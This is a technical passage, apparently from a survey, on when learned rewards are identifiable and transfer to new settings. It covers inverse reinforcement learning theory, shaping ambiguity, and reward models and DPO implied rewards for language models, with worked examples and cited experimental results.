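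The two-expert bound has very large constants. With the usual entropy bonus of weight α, it contains the factor exp(2R / (α(1 − γ))), where R is the largest reward. For the two-state example with rewards between −1 and 1, α = 1 and b = 0.75, the bound is about 10¹⁹ times ε₀. The number of demonstrations required by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's algorithm grows as 1/ε₀², so guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 point would take more than 10³⁸ demonstrations. Using the Tsallis entropy as the bonus instead lowers the multiplier to about 10¹³. They acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and leave open whether they can be improved. For more than two experts, their bound uses only the pair with the largest angle and does not account for any benefit from the others.

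The theorems also assume that the experts are optimal for the true reward. If they aren't, an extra error remains that no amount of data can remove.

### The windy gridworld

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the role of the angle on a 6 × 6 grid where an agent moves up, down, left or right. The wind strength is the probability that the wind pushes the agent one square further. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength, which was 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Both experts had the same reward, which was randomly +1 or −1 for ten randomly chosen state-action pairs and zero for all others. Each expert provided between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations of 100 steps. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten different true rewards.

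They then optimised the learned reward in two new environments. One had a south wind of strength 1. The other had no wind, but each action moved the agent in a different direction from before. For example, "right" moved it down and "up" moved it right.

Stronger wind increased the second principal angle between the experts' environments. As the angle grew, the learned reward came closer to the true one and the loss fell in both new environments. More demonstrations also brought the learned reward closer to the true one. When the angle was small, the result depended heavily on the algorithm's random starting reward, as one would expect if the tubes overlap in a long, thin region.

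The experiment supports using the angle to choose environments. It also suggests that the constants in the theorem are far too pessimistic, since a million demonstrations were enough for clear improvements. But the grid has only 36 states, and the paper lists tests on real applications as future work.

### Restricting rewards to states

An engineer who has only one environment can instead assume that the reward depends on the state alone. Two state-only rewards fit the same expert only if they differ by a shaping term that is the same for every action. Kang's resulting condition is that one expert determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when only constant potentials Φ produce such a term. In environment A, every potential produces one, so the expert reveals nothing about the reward. In environment B, any b above zero is enough to determine the reward in principle, but the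 observer still has to distinguish 49.8% from 50.2%.

The restriction isn't enough for the robot either. If the robot spends one more step at the customer or in the ditch, both the original reward and the 7.5-point reward have state-only versions, and both still explain the expert at p = 0.98. The robot has a real choice only at the depot, and the frequency of that one choice can't determine the rewards of several places.

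State-only rewards became popular through the adversarial method of Fu, Luo and Levine, who wanted to learn "disentangled" rewards that keep the same optimal policy when the transition law changes. Their classifier gives each step the score

f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

where g is meant to be the reward and h the potential. It estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where π is the agent's current policy. Once the agent behaves exactly like the expert, the best possible estimate is 1/2 everywhere, so f = log π(a | s). This is the expert's advantage, including the entropy bonus.

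In a deterministic environment with a state-only reward, the advantage is also r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

r(s) − g(s) − V(s) + h(s) = γ [ h(s') − V(s') ].

The left side depends only on s, so h − V must be the same for all states that can follow s. If these groups of next states overlap enough to connect the whole environment, h − V is constant everywhere, so g equals the true reward up to a constant.

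Kang lists four conditions that this argument needs: a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, a sufficiently connected environment that the data cover, and training that reaches the exact equilibrium. If any of them fails, the shaping ambiguity returns. With random transitions, for example, the score for the robot's short path would have to equal log π(short) whether the robot reaches the customer or lands in the ditch, so h would have to assign the same value to both. Kang adds that even a perfect equilibrium yields only the expert's choice probabilities, which econometricians estimate directly.

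Results in practice were mixed. In the maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues, described earlier, the state-only version did better than the state-action version after the wall moved but still far worse than the true reward.

### Is the training algorithm to blame?

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) defend the adversarial method in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They note that several groups found poor transfer and blamed it on the connectedness condition or gaps in the proof. Their own condition uses the matrix P of transition probabilities between states, averaged over the actions of the expert's policy. They argue that the method determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when P − I has rank n − 1, where I is the identity matrix and n is the number of states.

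Since P is usually unknown, they treat it as random, with every possible row of probabilities equally likely. As the number of states grows, exactly one singular value of P − I is zero and the others approach 1, so the rank condition holds with high probability. They get similar results when the engineer knows something about the environment, such as where the obstacles are. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the adversarial framework is sound and that poor transfer comes from unstable training. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that uses only fresh data from the current policy, then training the new policy with one that reuses old data. They report much better transfer with this combination.

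The advice on training may be useful, but the rank condition can't support the conclusion. Averaging over actions removes information about whether they differ. In environment A, P − I has rank 1, as the condition requires for two states, yet the true reward and its negative produce the same expert. The proof also needs the discount factor to approach 1, because γP − I has full rank for every γ below 1. An environment in which each state can lead directly to every other is also a poor model of a robot that moves one square at a time.

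### Assuming that the reward is simple

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that can change during a run of fixed length. The ambiguity is then greater, because each time step has its own free potential. One of the two assumptions they consider to reduce it is that the reward changes as rarely as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the run, extends each interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy, and then starts a new interval. They prove that this finds the fewest possible changes in polynomial time.

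Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid with runs of 50 steps and five changes in the true reward. It found all five changes when given the expert's exact policy or 8 million demonstrations. With 1 million demonstrations it found 3.5 on average, and with 200,000 it found only 1.1. They consider this an advantage because the algorithm fits a simpler reward when data are scarce. It is also a risk for transfer, because a missing change may matter in another environment, as the missing ditch penalty does for the robot.

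The other assumption is that the rewards at all time steps are weighted sums of the same few unknown features. If the rewards are written as the columns of a matrix, one per time step, the task is to find the lowest-rank matrix that explains the expert's behaviour. That problem is hard, so Shehab and colleagues instead minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is a convex problem.

They learned such a reward from the exact policy of an expert in an open grid, then optimised it in a grid with barriers and in another with "sticky" squares, where the agent stays put with probability 0.8. The table uses log-likelihood to measure how well each policy predicts the behaviour of an agent with the true reward. Values closer to zero are better.

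| Policy | Barriers | Sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal for the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy carried over | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Optimal for a reward from dynamic IRL | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Optimal for a reward from maximum-entropy IRL | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The low-rank reward transferred almost perfectly to the grid with barriers. Re-optimising a badly determined reward can be worse than keeping the old policy, as happened there with both older methods. But the comparison favours the new method, because the true reward was a sum of two features. The maximum-entropy method had access to those features but could only produce a reward that stays the same throughout the run.

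When the engineer knows the features in advance, only their weights remain to be learned. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that the squared error in the weights then falls in proportion to 1/N for N demonstrations. The proof doesn't need the assumption in their 2024 theorems that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency. In deterministic environments where some choice of weights explains the expert exactly, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

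This error counts each combination of weights according to how strongly it affects the expert's behaviour in training. The estimate of a combination that has almost no effect there can still be far from the true value, and that combination may matter a great deal in another environment. Suppose the value of state 1 is the only unknown weight in environment B, and its true value is 1. After 1,000 observed choices in state 0, the standard error is about 0.7 at b = 0.1 but about 7 at b = 0.01. Both errors shrink at the same rate with more observations, but reaching the same precision takes 100 times as many choices at b = 0.01.

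## Applying the checks to reward models for language models

A reward model for a language model scores answers to prompts, and developers train the language model to write answers with high scores. Unlike the delivery robot's engineers, these developers know the transition law exactly, except when a tool or a user replies. They mostly have to worry about new prompts and about using the same reward model to train a different language model.

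### Writing as a decision process

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) treat the text so far as the state, so the prompt is the starting state. Each action appends one token (a word or part of a word) to the text. The run ends with a special end token, and there is normally no discounting. The reward model usually scores only the finished answer, so the whole reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x arrives with the last token.

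Since each token leads to exactly one next state, next-state averaging could only alter transitions that never happen. Shaping is still possible, and comparisons can't rule it out. People typically compare two answers to the same prompt, and the exponential rule depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding any c(x) that depends only on the prompt leaves that difference unchanged, so even unlimited comparisons determine the reward only up to c(x). A shaping term whose potential Φ is zero at the end of the answer adds −Φ(x) to every answer's total, and −Φ(x) also depends only on the prompt.

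### When the prompt term matters

The prompt term is harmless when a system picks the best of several answers to one prompt, or trains on prompts that the language model can't influence. It matters when a system compares scores across prompts. Suppose two answers to one prompt score 5 and 4, and two answers to another score 2 and 1. A developer who keeps the best two answers for a training set takes both from the first prompt. If 6 points are added to each of the second prompt's scores, the developer takes both from the second prompt instead, even though the order of the answers to each prompt hasn't changed.

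Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured the effect in *Poolwise*. They used 378 prompts with four answers each, all rated by people for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and had six reward models each select the top 30% of all the answers. The selected answers had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt. This simplification preserves every ranking within a prompt, but it replaced 23% to 50% of the selected answers and lowered their average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop was for a model trained only on comparisons, whose prompt term carried useful information even though the training data did not determine it.

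Ratings can determine the prompt term, because a model fitted to them has to match each prompt's average. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without that requirement. The larger models without it ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%), but the answers they selected were rated 0.12 points lower. Comparing answers to different prompts is another option, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both answers to share a prompt.

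The prompt term also matters when the assistant influences what the user asks next. Suppose a complete answer scores 5 and ends the conversation, while a partial answer scores 4 and leads to a follow-up question whose best answer scores 0. If training adds up the scores, the complete answer wins by 5 to 4. Adding 3 points to every answer to the follow-up question doesn't change how answers to the same prompt compare, but the partial answer now wins by 7 to 5. Shaping would also subtract 3 points from the partial answer, which would keep its total at 4.

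### The equivalence class in direct preference optimisation

Developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the version from before this stage of training. With a penalty of weight β, the optimal policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z(x) directly, because it sums over every possible answer. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearrange the equation to

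r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison between two answers to the same prompt. A developer can therefore fit the policy to the comparisons without training a separate reward model.

The method treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same comparisons and have the same optimal policy under the penalty. Each class contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π/π_ref), since adding a nonzero function of the prompt would stop the probabilities from summing to 1. This "implied reward" is a canonical form, like the ones EPIC and STARC use.

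For single tokens, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that the implied reward is

β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V(s') − V(s),

where V is the optimal value function, including the penalty. This is potential shaping with V as the potential. The delivery robot's advantage, used as a reward, stored the old policy because it contained an average over next states. With certain transitions there is no average, and the tokens of a finished answer add up to r(x, y) − V(x). A developer can therefore optimise the implied reward again with a different β or reference model. *RED* (2024) uses the same invariance to justify spreading an answer's score over its tokens.

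The earlier condition on how runs end still applies. If a length limit cuts an answer off, the value of the unfinished text stays in the total reward, so a promising beginning can outscore a complete answer.

As with the entropy bonus, rescaling the reward changes the policy unless β changes by the same factor, because the policy depends on r/β. Suppose the reference model writes a good answer 1% of the time and an ordinary one 99% of the time, and the good answer scores 1 point more. At β = 1, the optimal policy writes the good answer 2.7% of the time. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises this to 99.6%.

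### When a tool or a user replies

A search engine or a user can reply to the same message in different ways, which makes the next state uncertain again. Suppose an assistant can answer from memory and score 8, or search first and score 10 if the search works and 0 if it fails. In training the search works 90% of the time, so searching scores 9 on average. If the reference model chooses each option half the time and β = 1, the optimal policy searches 73% of the time. Its implied reward is −0.62 for answering from memory and 0.38 for searching, whether or not the search works.

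If the search later works only 60% of the time, re-optimising the original scores lowers the rate of searching to 12%. Re-optimising the implied reward leaves the rate at 73%, because that reward has the tool's old reliability built into it. The robot's flat reward of 9.6 for the short path fails in the same way.

DPO can also go wrong before the tool changes, because the standard loss leaves out a term for each outside reply. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) derives this term, which equals the value after the reply minus its average over possible replies. In the example, the term is +1 when the search works and −9 when it fails. It is zero for a program that always returns the same output for the same code, as most mathematical tools do, but not for a human user or another language model.

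Omitting this term can reverse which option the policy prefers. If the search works 78% of the time, it is worth only 7.8, and the optimal policy searches 45% of the time. But people who compare one transcript of each kind prefer the search in 69% of cases, because a failed search loses only one comparison, however bad the result is. DPO fits this percentage and searches 69% of the time. A separate reward model trained on the same comparisons can avoid the error, because the transcript it scores includes the search result. *Building Math Agents* proposes estimating the missing term with a value network, but leaves that to later work.

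### The same ranking can train a different policy

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly a language model learns from different rewards in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* The usual training methods raise the probability of answers that score above the current average. If all the likely answers to a prompt have nearly the same score, learning is slow even when they are ranked correctly. The researchers prove that as the variance of these scores shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3.

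In the main experiment, a large reward model served as the true reward for a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Five other reward models ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly. A sixth ranked every pair correctly but compressed the differences between the answers' rewards, so its reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. The true reward rose much more slowly with the sixth model than with less accurate ones. Across the rewards tested, improvement after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. Training on some inaccurate models worked better at first than training on the true reward, although longer training can reverse such a lead.

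A simplification that compresses scores but keeps their order can make training much slower. Adding a term that depends only on the prompt doesn't have this effect, because it shifts the scores of all answers to that prompt equally. How well a reward model works for training also depends on the language model. When researchers trained several language models with four public reward models, no reward model was best for all of them.

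*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines individual reward errors. Giving a mediocre answer too low a score can speed up learning if the language model would otherwise settle on that answer. Errors on answers that the language model almost never writes have little effect, at least for a while. The proof, for a simplified model with one prompt, shows that this period may be short. With errors of size 1 and feature vectors of length 1, keeping the policies trained with and without the errors within 1% of each other for one unit of training time requires the affected answers to have a combined starting probability below one in a million. For two units, the limit is about four in a hundred billion.

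### Implied rewards on unfamiliar text

In theory, DPO loses nothing by using an implied reward, since every equivalence class contains one. But training data cover few of the possible answers, and models with implied and explicit rewards generalise differently to the rest. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two using the same data, loss and starting models. The explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to reflect meaning. The implied reward depends on the probability of each particular token, so raising it for one answer can lower it for a paraphrase.

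In a small test, both kinds of reward model were trained to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. Both ranked every pair correctly with the original wording. When the answers used different words with the same meaning, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implied ones ranked only 2% correctly. The table gives the accuracy in larger tests, averaged over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

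| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

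Explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit ones on new wording, but not on new subjects. After training on mathematics, both kinds scored close to chance on chat and code. Two rewards that agree on every training comparison can therefore disagree when the text changes.

### Tests with new prompts and new policies

Several 2026 benchmarks make changes that should not affect the score. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) rewords the task while a vision-language model judges the same robot behaviour. When only the words changed, GPT-5.1 scored 0.153 on one measure of inconsistency (lower is better), and a dedicated reward model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.034. GPT-5.1 scored 0.300 when the instruction switched between describing the action and describing the goal. *EST-PRM* (2026) adds redundant steps to a chain of reasoning without changing its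 answer, and finds that models that score each step are sensitive to these additions in different ways.

A change in people's preferences is harder to handle. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a reward model trained on one set of safety preferences improved greatly on that set, but its transfer score on another safety set was negative.

Retraining tests whether a learned reward can train a new policy to behave well. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) argued for such tests after finding that some rewards in simpler control tasks worked for the policy trained alongside them but failed to train a new one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) ran the test on repaired rewards for traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response. The new policies were close to optimal in all three tasks,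 but the glucose policy got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a reward against the answer key on all 25,600 answers that a language model wrote during a training run. The reward estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Its average calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more standard judge, and the average reward never exceeded the true accuracy. This is good evidence that the reward is reliable on the answers from that run, though another starting model could write different ones.

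### Which certificates are feasible

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of 500 tokens, a single prompt has 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible answers. Nobody can write down a linear program with a constraint for every state, so nobody can compute a complete list of reduced costs. Exact optimality maps over all possible texts are also infeasible to compute, as are the rank condition and principal angles for learning from several experts.

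Proofs based on the form of a rewrite work at any size. If a developer adds a known prompt or shaping term, algebra is enough to prove that the two rewards are equivalent for all texts, under the conditions given above. Without a known formula, the developer can score several answers to one prompt with both rewards and subtract. The difference must be the same for every answer, so one exception disproves the equivalence. Agreement among the scored answers, however many there are, does not prove it.

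Reduced costs, ranges and tolerances are also easy to compute for a fixed list of answers. If the best of 16 answers leads by 0.3 points, rounding every score to the nearest tenth can reduce the lead by at most 0.1, so that answer still ranks first.

The loss bound needs a limit ε on the difference between the two rewards for every possible answer. Since the score arrives only once, the loss is then at most 2ε, and under the penalty no answer's optimal probability changes by more than a factor of exp(2ε/β). We can't establish ε by sampling, but we can sometimes derive it from the network's structure. An explicit reward model multiplies an internal vector h by a list of weights u. If the simplification changes only u, the scores differ by at most the length of the change times the length of h, and many networks limit the length of h by design. If h has length at most 64 and the change has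 length 0.001, ε is 0.064. There is no comparably simple bound for a smaller network trained to imitate the original.

Distances such as EPIC and STARC can only be estimated from samples. Subtracting the average score of reference answers, as in *Poolwise*, removes the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt before the comparison. A developer can also compare which answers score highest. If the same answer out of 16 scores highest under both rewards for each of 3,000 randomly drawn prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that the top answers differ on less than 0.1% of such prompts. This holds for prompts from the same source and answers from the same language model, so a change in either requires a new sample.

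We can make a small exact map for a tool if a few probabilities describe it well. In the search example, searching is the better choice under the original scores when it works more than 80% of the time. If a simplified reward gives 4 points instead of 0 after a failed search, that threshold falls to 67%. Ignoring the penalty, the two rewards then favour different choices when the search works between 67% and 80% of the time.
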